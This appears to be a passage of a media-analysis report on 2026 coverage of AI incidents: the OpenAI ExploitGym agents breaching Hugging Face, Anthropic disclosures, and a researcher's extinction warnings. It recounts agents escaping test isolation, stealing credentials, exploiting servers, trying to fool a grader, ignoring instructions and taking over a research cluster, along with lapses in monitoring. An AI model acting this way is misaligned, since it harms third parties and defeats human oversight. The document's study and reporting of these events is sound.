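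Some disclosures are difficult to explain as advertising. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If even a careless mistake counts as publicity because it shows how capable the models are, no disclosure could be evidence against the charge that companies publish frightening results to advertise themselves. Advertising should also benefit the company, and Carma's count of press coverage for 2025 found little sign that Anthropic benefited, though it did not measure what investors or governments thought.

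Publishing tests also lets outsiders disagree with the company. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible", but it thought that other worrying behaviour might have gone undetected and recommended a deeper investigation of whether the model recognises tests. The blackmail test led Kutasov and colleagues to the gap in Claude's training. Repairing that gap is a reason to run such tests, but Anthropic could have done so without telling anyone, so only the outside scrutiny is a reason to publish them.

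Goldman wanted companies to publish more and to supply the context, but admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to do both. The Mythos story suggests that secrecy would not produce calmer coverage. A reader who doubted that Claude had blackmailed its creators could check page 28 of the system card. According to Straight Arrow, the NSA has not said what it found in its tests, so a reader who doubts that Mythos broke into the agency's systems has to weigh a senator's memory of a briefing against the word of an unnamed official.

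## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach in the press

The Hugging Face breach has a far better public record than the Mythos story. Within six weeks, the victim, the company responsible and a team of outside investigators had all published accounts. The two longest total nearly 130 pages. Readers can check the coverage against these accounts week by week.

### What happened, and when

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models hack, and it meant each agent to work alone and offline. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way in. Agents stuck on those tasks found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service.

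The fullest account of what the agents did next is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents reached the internet, collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used these along with flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its servers. About 700 agents took part. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

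The agents did not need Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), "The agents did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

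Press accounts differ on when the breach happened. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, dated the attacks on Hugging Face "from May to late July". Straight Arrow placed the hack on the weekend before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, a week too late. OpenAI's August technical report resolves most of the disagreement.

| Dates in 2026 | What agents did | Whose systems |
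|---|---|---|
| 8 May to 5 July | Left notes for one another, reached the internet, took administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI's |
| 10 to 13 July | Used exposed credentials, ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and some internal data | Hugging Face's |
| 13 to 19 July | Took administrator control of a research cluster | OpenAI's |

The breach of Hugging Face took four days in July, and the behaviour behind it goes back to May. Olson's date may come from two incidents on 13 and 26 May, when agents in other training runs also used exposed Hugging Face logins, once to look for a file and once to create a repository. OpenAI found no evidence connecting these incidents with the July breach.

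### An attacker nobody could name

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose agents had carried it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called the intrusion a "campaign" and attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company's staff wrote about "the attacker" and "the adversary", reported the matter to law enforcement, and guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one with downloadable weights. They offered no motive. They were describing what this report earlier called misuse, which was reasonable because a person with bad intentions was by far the most likely explanation.

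Hugging Face was the only company whose conduct came up. It admitted that its own data-processing software had let the attacker in and apologised for the disruption. It also complained that when its staff tried to analyse the attack with AI companies' leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

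Five days before OpenAI came forward, one reader commented under the notice, "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another answered, "Terminator 3, but yeah." The comments illustrate well Galtung and Ruge's point about the unexpected event in a familiar pattern.

The news site Axios covered the notice on 20 July in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The article focused on an "AI agent framework" and treated the story as important because it marked a shift from hacking with AI's help to hacking led by AI. It credited the claims to Hugging Face and repeated them accurately, but a reader would still have pictured a criminal behind the attack. That same day, OpenAI's security staff were matching credentials from their own investigation with the ones Hugging Face had reported stolen.

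### "The models" take over the story

OpenAI came forward on 21 July in a post whose cheerful title had the two companies "partner to address" a security incident. OpenAI (2026) made the models the subject of nearly every important sentence. It wrote that they identified flaws, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and searched for a way in because they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Since nobody had directed the agents at Hugging Face, this account turned a story about misuse into one about misalignment.

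OpenAI disclosed that it had deliberately run the models with reduced refusals and without the filters that block risky requests from customers, to measure their full ability. But it described the test environment as "highly isolated" and left out everything that had gone wrong there before 8 July. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true, but the alert had come three days after Hugging Face's public notice.

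The post was explicitly preliminary, and the people who wrote it may not have known about the earlier warnings. Either way, a reporter working from it on 21 July had very little to report about OpenAI's conduct.

Coverage of the breach varied. CNBC's headline was "OpenAI cyber models broke out of training environment to hack Hugging Face". ABC7, a local television station, reported that the company's technology had "acted on its own". Straight Arrow's reporter cited these two as evidence that national media had mostly adopted the press release's framing. Trade publications were blunter. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) ended its headline with "It was us", a fair paraphrase, though OpenAI never wrote those words. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reported that the company "admitted" its models had breached Hugging Face in "a security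 test gone wrong". A verb like "admitted" draws attention to the company's responsibility without adding new facts.

Press coverage changed some details, as it had with the blackmail test. OpenAI had written that Hugging Face "potentially" held solutions, but Straight Arrow's article stated that it did. ITPro described the unreleased model as "cyber-focused", but OpenAI had said only that it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and ran with reduced refusals. A month later, OpenAI explained that it had trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. OpenAI caused some of the confusion itself by first calling the model "pre-release", which suggests a planned product. A week later, it corrected this and described the model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

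Security specialists noticed gaps in the coverage. Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in reducing the guardrails, isolating the agents badly and not watching them closely enough to stop them. He was largely right on all three, though he was inferring this from the outcome. Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, wrote that both companies came out looking great, OpenAI for its frightening capability and Hugging Face for its openness. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* granted that the escape made "a memorable headline" but described its lessons as old ones about isolating software and guarding credentials.

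Within two days of the post, two members of Congress had introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems, so lawmakers were already using the July account of events.

### Two reports on one day

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter post, and METR and Redwood published their reports. OpenAI's account finally put the company's own conduct on record. In late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service they were using. Staff rebuilt it while the leaders of the response still didn't understand what the message board meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

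OpenAI also disclosed that it had not been running its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company wrote, "This incident should never have occurred", and called it a "warning shot". The sentences about safeguards have "we" as their subject, which is rare in the July post's account of the incident.

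Wijk and colleagues focused on the agents throughout, partly because of the agreement they worked under. It covered seven questions, nearly all about the agents, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its investigation, which left OpenAI to examine itself. OpenAI also set the dates and could redact confidential material. A reporter who naturally assumed that the independent report was more critical than OpenAI's own would have found almost nothing in it about who at OpenAI ignored what.

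Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong argued about these limits. They reminded one commenter of an inquiry into Sam Altman's conduct that the commenter considered a cover-up. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved incomplete. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They acknowledged that a wish not to scare other companies away from outside scrutiny had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

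The reported motive also changed. In July, OpenAI said the models were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues sorted the motives that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
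| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that many agents could use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators sorted the agents by main motive and found that about 60 percent were after the grader and about 30 percent were after solutions or other agents' records. The grader was probably the more common target because many agents had already written that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal.

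The difference from July is real but easy to exaggerate, since 89 of the 100 also mentioned solutions or records. The numbers are also less reliable than they look, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. In its August post, OpenAI still named looking up solutions online as "a primary driver", but agreed that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the grader.

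The description "hyperfocused," used in July, least fits the finding that agents drifted away from the test. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the result, which an agent fixated on its own score would not have done. Nor would such an agent have stopped reasoning about its own task altogether, as OpenAI wrote that some did.

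Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, first posted as a thread on X, takes about five minutes to read and keeps the qualifications. It describes the Hugging Face attack as an "offshoot" of the agents' efforts to cheat, states what the agreement with OpenAI had excluded, and includes the finding that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. It had far fewer readers than another summary.

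### Agent civilizations

On 30 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, presented as a plain-English explanation of the reports. Announcing it on X, he claimed that at OpenAI "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations got started, then got wiped out", and that the third had taken over part of the company. According to Olson, he wrote about the frustration the agents "felt", called their cooperation a conspiracy, described agents whose runs ended as having "died", and compared one coordinating agent to Philip II of Macedon and another to Alexander the Great.

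Much of this has some basis. Three is a defensible count if it includes the message board that OpenAI wiped in early July, the one agents rebuilt on 8 July, and the later agents who found its remains and carried on. Agents did take control of a research cluster at OpenAI on 19 July. They also used the word "sacrifice" themselves. One coordinating agent told another to go ahead with a risky experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", a video game term that here meant almost certainly failing the task.

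Wijk and colleagues had the same transcripts and called these episodes "self-risking experiments", but they also wrote of "peer altruism" and of agents expressing "great excitement". OpenAI's post has a section on an "ecosystem of misalignment" and an agent that "forgot its initial qualms". Olson contrasted Patel's drama with the company's "less cinematic" explanation. That contrast is fair for the post's list of causes but less so for the rest of it.

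The word "civilization" is misleading mainly because it implies too much order. Agents overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to stop, and in one case gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan. During the days the investigators studied, the agents never found a general way past the grader. The anecdotes also call for caution, for a reason that readers of Patel's summary could easily miss. The investigators had six days and more than a thousand enormous transcripts, too many to read, so AI agents picked out many of the anecdotes for them. The investigators warned that these assistants tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents' work was. By the time a story reached X, an AI had often chosen and summarised it, and a researcher and then a podcaster had retold it.

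Olson reports Patel quoting an agent as saying, "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice." In the version that Wijk and colleagues printed, the agent's gut says "don't throw away" its remaining budget. The agent then weighs fairness and the benefit to the others and decides to go ahead anyway. Either Patel or Olson made the cut, which turned a reluctant calculation into an impulse towards self-sacrifice. Olson used the line to argue that nothing shows the agent felt emotion. She may well be right, but the original is also much less dramatic than the version she was objecting to.

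Replies came within hours. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the summary "dangerously misleading" in a post that drew about 685,000 views in a day. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reprinted most of the post in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth objected to many of the summary's phrases. Agents do not experience time, he wrote, so they cannot feel that they have spent a week banging their heads against a wall, and they cannot die because they were never alive. He argued that such language distracts from the lax testing that allowed the breach, obscures why the agents did what they did, and encourages calls for AI rights on the ground that agents might suffer.

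Others played down the incident. "Civilizations? Haha!" wrote Jared Kubin, a hedge fund investor, who said the agents had merely written text files to a shared drive. He reasonably asked where the humans were. But he also said the exposed credentials were in public code repositories, whereas OpenAI had reported finding them in a public dataset. The credentials only got the agents into ordinary user accounts. The agents needed previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get from there to its servers, and this step alarmed security specialists.

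### Can software go rogue?

A quieter version of the dispute over Patel's essay had begun in July over the phrase "going rogue". Johannes Klingebiel, the media researcher quoted earlier, was referring to this phrase when he complained that companies shift the blame onto the model. In October, Anika Collier Navaroli made the same argument to reporters in her Columbia Journalism Review column *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, and blamed them for "borrowing the companies' own anthropomorphizing language".

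The charge is wrong about the word "rogue", which appears in neither Hugging Face's notice nor OpenAI's post of 21 July. Reporters and commentators, including Klingebiel, introduced it. OpenAI did use the word "hyperfocused", and it wrote a long run of sentences that describe what the models did and hardly mention what the company did.

Patel gave a practical defence in an addendum that Olson quotes. "I don't see the value in refusing to use the language of intention", he wrote, when the behaviour is hard to make sense of without it. A more modest defence is that the agents did act outside their instructions, and reporters need to be able to say so.

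The METR and Redwood findings support part of each side's case. The agents were instructed to use one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. They often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, and then went on. One reasoned, "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agents went rogue if the term means acting outside instructions while writing down that one is doing so. More than 90 percent of the agents already on the message board joined the attack. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it amounted to tricking a real person. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

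But the phrase usually also implies turning against one's masters to pursue an aim of one's own, and the evidence for that is thin. The investigators searched for reasoning about hiding from people and found only rare, weak examples. The strongest were bland descriptions attached to malicious files, aimed at Hugging Face. The elaborate attempts to doctor the record were aimed at an automated grader that did not exist. OpenAI had set the agents' starting aim, a passing score. Olson's column against loaded language nonetheless opens with agents that "deceived their human overseers", a stronger claim about their intentions than the investigators made.

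Navaroli compared the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering how the password had worked on an earlier holiday. In her telling, the child was not rogue but had "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation". The comparison makes the agents' behavior seem less alarming, but it relies on motivation, which the critics say software lacks. The cases also differ in that nobody had told the child to stay offline.

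Seth compares agents following their code to water finding its way down a slope. The comparison is equally true of the agents that joined the attack and the ones that refused, so it can't help a reader understand why most joined.

The critics have a stronger case about responsibility. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI also found that probing for hidden files and grading code had become more common during a training run behind the research model, and that training later rewarded it. People chose those conditions, and a story that opens with a machine breaking free but never mentions them leaves out most of what anyone could fix.

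July's coverage left out the June alert and the late-May sighting because OpenAI had not disclosed them, not because of the words reporters chose. A reporter who wrote "the software executed commands" on 22 July would have left them out too. Once OpenAI published them, Olson could use them in a column a few weeks later. A reporter could have learned more in July by asking OpenAI when it first noticed the agents talking to each other than by choosing a different verb.

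Making OpenAI the subject doesn't solve the problem either. Navaroli wrote of "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face", which correctly holds the company responsible but suggests that somebody there decided to do it. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that the company was not monitoring" is only a little longer, and it identifies who acted and who was responsible without making any claim about the agents' minds.

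### The Associated Press guidance

In September 2026 the Associated Press told journalists, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand", in a passage that Navaroli quoted. It said they should instead explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. The AP's style rules matter more than most because many newsrooms follow them and many more print its copy.

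The rule restated advice that the agency's stylebook has given since 2023, which is to avoid giving AI systems human characteristics or calling them "he" or "she". Nicole Meir announced the guidance in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* and added a reminder that the people who build these systems have biases and aims of their own. AP's *AI*, reprinted in a university guide, explains that the systems have no thoughts or feelings but can respond in ways that give that impression. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the May 2026 edition added an entry on the "AI agent". The entry describes agents as systems designed "to act autonomously" for a person or institution, and it advises writers to explain what the agent is for.

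The agency's rule doesn't fully support either side of the dispute over the word "rogue." It bans verbs that attribute mental states to AI but allows verbs of action, so its reporters may write that agents broke into servers but not that they wanted an answer key. The agency's own June headline, in which Anthropic's model "found" vulnerabilities, clearly complies.

The rule helps even with findings about reasoning, which are the hard cases. It replaces "The agents knew it was wrong" with "Agents wrote that the attack was outside the task and carried on", which is also more accurate, because the investigators were working from the agents' written reasoning. Similarly, "They wanted to cheat the grader" becomes a statement that 97 of 100 agents mentioned the grader in their reasoning as they joined the attack, which readers can check. The resulting sentences are clunkier, as Olson conceded in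 her own case for plainer language.

The rule cannot make reporters ask about conduct. Asking "who built it" gives the name OpenAI, which every story after 21 July included. None of the four items on the agency's list would have prompted anyone to ask who had seen the June alert and let the test continue.

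## The September 2026 coverage of extinction warnings

Thirteen days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face breach, a little-known 27-year-old British mathematician named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He did this work at OpenAI until moving to Anthropic for the last four months. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Within a day of posting, Coxon was on national television.

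### The first days

Coxon had already given the Wall Street Journal an interview. According to a Greek summary, Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he told the paper that colleagues now spoke of "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In a thread on X, he added that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives use milder words with the press than in private. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

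Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same evening that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *Follow the Power*, an article by Amuse on X in a partisan newsletter, gives the times of the first evening's events to the minute.

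| Date (times are US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September, 7:46 pm | The Wall Street Journal publishes its exclusive |
| 8 September, 8:04 pm | Coxon posts his thread |
| 8 September, 9:27 pm | Hubinger endorses it and gives his estimate |
| 9 September | Coxon's round of television interviews is under way, and he has a Wikipedia article |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress |
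| 24 September | The news site Pirate Wires reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon |

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) kept the story in the news after the interviews. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, cited the Hugging Face breach, and said companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to copy Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators the access of an employee. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Each famous person's reply became a new story, as in what researchers call media hypes, bursts of coverage that feed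 on themselves.

Hugging Face was the victim of the breach and had agreed to nothing, but some coverage made it sound like a participant. Financial Express quoted Amodei's name for the breach, the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which can sound like something the two companies did together. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described an agent "deployed in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an "experiment" by both companies.

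### The size of the storm

Coxon's first post had 104 million views by the afternoon of 9 September, according to the newsletter writer Jack Hopkins (2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Amuse on X counted 123 million within 24 hours, and the total reached 173 million by 25 September, so about 70 percent of those views came on the first day. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the totals include repeat views and people who scrolled past without reading.

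Actions that took some effort are better evidence. A Wall Street Journal story from the end of that week, which Hindustan Times reprinted, reported that traffic to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, a record for the page. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, heard from his publisher that he had sold more copies that Wednesday than he usually does in a week. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit funded mostly by grants, received several unexpected donations from individuals, including one of $40,000. These figures come from one or two days, and they are clearer evidence that people were curious about the warnings than that they believed them.

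The Journal also reported that two parents at a field hockey game had asked a New Jersey congressman what was going on, and that a Miami pastor had taken questions about AI at Bible study. The paper had a stake in this story because it was describing the effect of its own exclusive. But it included people who were unmoved. None of the dozen or so chief executives at a Bay Area event, for example, took seriously the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

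Nobody appears to have published a count of articles or broadcasts for the month. The usual definition of a media storm requires at least a week of heavy coverage and a large share of the news. This episode meets the first requirement, since Texas Public Radio was still explaining it on 26 September in *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Post views and book sales can't show whether it meets the second. A team using the collection method of Ryazanov and colleagues could find out by comparing the same 18 sites in August, September and October.

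### From "could" to "will"

Mediaite, an American site that covers the media, ran a headline in which Coxon warned that AI "Will Kill Us All" within a decade. Coxon had written "could", and he had attributed the belief to the people building AI rather than making the prediction himself. The headline also changed the deadline from "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030, to "within a decade", which means 2036 and was Hubinger's time frame. The article quoted Coxon's post correctly, but Durante (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Burns It All Down as He Quits*, wrote that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic instead of four months.

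Durante's short article misrepresented Coxon as certain of extinction, and it also misreported Hubinger's view. Hubinger had explained in a second post that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Durante reported this as a belief that "the possibility of human extinction is low".

Other reports were more careful with the argument but still strengthened some phrases. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained that Coxon had called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake, and that Hubinger's number was a personal estimate. But where Hubinger had written that Anthropic did "not yet" have a plan and was "not clearly on track" to get one, Stanciuc dropped both hedges, writing that the company "has no plan" and "is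 not on a path to finding one". Hopkins's headline called Hubinger "His Safety Chief", as though he had been Coxon's boss, but the two worked on different things.

Coxon himself gave the most important qualification in the interviews, telling CNN's Anderson Cooper, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He said the worst that current models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. On NBC he said the danger was about a year away, but that some people thought six months was plausible and that it could also take two or three years.

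Two of nine reports from the days after the resignation, in five languages, carried this. They were a Spanish-language round-up of the interviews by Infobae, whose reporter called it the most important correction to the headline, and IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Durante had only Hubinger's version. The other six had neither:

- Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Coxon
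- Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, an Indian rewrite of that interview
- Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*
- Reporter.gr's summary of the Journal interview
- Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, from Turkey
- Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, from Croatia

These nine reports are a small, non-random sample of the coverage. Some of the omissions also have an innocent explanation. The Turkish and Croatian reporters translated nearly all of Coxon's thread, which only implies the caveat by describing systems that will "soon" be superhuman. In the blackmail story, headlines dropped caveats that Anthropic had published, whereas here the thread lacked the caveat, and a reporter could get it only by watching television or by asking. Including it would have changed the reported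 timing of the danger more than its size, but readers who think today's chatbots are about to kill them have misunderstood Coxon.

The word "whistleblower" also caused confusion. Mills used it in her headline, the Free Press Journal copied it, and Texas Public Radio called Coxon a "researcher-turned-whistleblower". He rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets, according to a Journal profile in Hindustan Times, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. When Wired asked him whether the company was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet". Amuse on X quoted that answer in support of a complaint by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that reporters had treated a forecast as a disclosure.

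The point about the label is a good one, but it leaves out Coxon's testimony that senior people express more fear in private than in public. That claim is about the present, and reporters can check it by asking those people. Hubinger supported it under his own name 83 minutes later.

### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

Gizmodo's staff were "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what they called Coxon's "not-at-all breaking news". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case in a 2014 book. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. That May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, a 22-word sentence whose signatories included Hinton, Altman and Amodei. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their book in 2025. A documentary on AI risk by the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher followed in March 2026, but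 it had less effect than he had hoped.

Famous people signed the 2023 statement and Coxon was unknown, so on that basis Galtung and Ruge would have expected the statement to get more coverage. Their other news values favour Coxon.

| | 2023 statement | Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Hundreds of signatories | One man, who can be interviewed |
| Who is blamed | Nobody | OpenAI and Anthropic, by name |
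| When the danger comes | No date | By the end of the decade |
| Cost to the speaker | Very little | A job, and shares that would have vested in two months |
| Recent event to point to | None on this scale | The Hugging Face breach |

The cost mattered to reporters, and Mills built her story around the unvested shares. Coxon cited them to answer the charge that his warning was marketing, telling her that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, she reported. The 2023 signatories included men whose companies were selling the technology they warned about, which made their statement easy to dismiss as advertising.

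Coxon himself told Wired that his words got through because of the recent run of AI agents escaping their test environments. On CNN he used the breach as his main example, saying that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company "entirely of their own accord". That description leaves out the aim OpenAI had set them, but Coxon could point a television audience to a real event, which Hinton could not do in 2023. OpenAI had also told reporters the week before that its newest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

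The breach can't be the whole explanation, because other warnings came after it or close to it and did not cause a media storm. More than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories endorsed pacing development in July, according to the writer Tyler Johnston. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon, and later wrote on X that humanity might not survive the race to build machines smarter than people. Another safety researcher had left Anthropic earlier in the year to write poetry, warning that the world was in danger.

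The July endorsement is the most informative of these because it involved a thousand times as many insiders as Coxon's thread and coincided with one of the summer's largest news events, but it lacked a person for a story to follow. Benton's departure had a person but, it seems, no accusation and no newspaper interview timed to match it. The evidence leans towards a combined explanation, in which the breach made editors and readers receptive and a resignation with someone to blame and a deadline gave them a story. One case cannot show how much each part contributed.

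### The charge of orchestration

Sacks set out the case on the All-In podcast, and partisan outlets expanded it. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) made it on the conservative site Townhall on 10 September. Amuse on X gave the fullest version. It argued that somebody had briefed the Journal in advance, because the paper's article appeared 18 minutes before Coxon's thread. Coxon's account had almost no history, but within 15 minutes three professional advocates had reposted the thread with comments: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In 2025 the fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had recommended $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

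Coxon has admitted some of this. He told CNN that he drafted the thread in a Google Doc with a friend and asked other friends to repost it so it might "go a bit viral", as Infobae reported in Spanish. He told the Journal that he made the decision alone and then consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who does not sympathise with the campaigners, thought that Coxon's fear was heartfelt but that an organised effective-altruist network had produced his publicity (*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, 2026).

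When Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, Coxon answered, "Not at all." On 24 September Pirate Wires, which covers Silicon Valley, reported that a communications firm called DEY. had been working with him on media appearances. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. If the report is right, his answer was false or at best very narrow. He may have thought Baier was asking about his decision to resign, but that is a charitable reading.

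If Coxon gave a false answer about publicity, that would be a reason to check Coxon's other statements, but it would not mean the warning was invented. Asianet Newsable also makes this clear, and Hubinger and Amodei have confirmed the warning's central claim about what people in the industry believe. Orchestration also does not fully explain the size of the response. The same advocates and much of the same money were available for the 2025 book, and DEY.'s clients have included Yudkowsky, one of its authors, yet the book got a far smaller response. An organised network can supply the first few reposts and some bookings, but this one had been trying to get this much attention for years.

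The theory also gives the companies a weak motive. Its proponents argue that the biggest companies want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. This may be true of some executives, but a departing employee accusing the company of gambling with everyone's life would be a strange form of advertising, especially a few weeks after Anthropic's own models had broken into real systems.

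Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, made the same accusation against the critics of AI safety. He collected more than 10,000 posts from X with keyword searches and AI tools, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-funded political groups. Johnston conceded that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, and that some heavy posters had no known industry ties. His method has the same weakness as the minute-by-minute timeline. He searched for accounts pushing the attacks, so he was bound to find them, and either a campaign or a crowd of annoyed people would produce a spike after a huge news event.

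### Who counted as an expert

In an essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball was dismayed by how little anyone questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and by reporters' assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks reporters accept the word of industry insiders, whether enthusiasts or doomers, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box".

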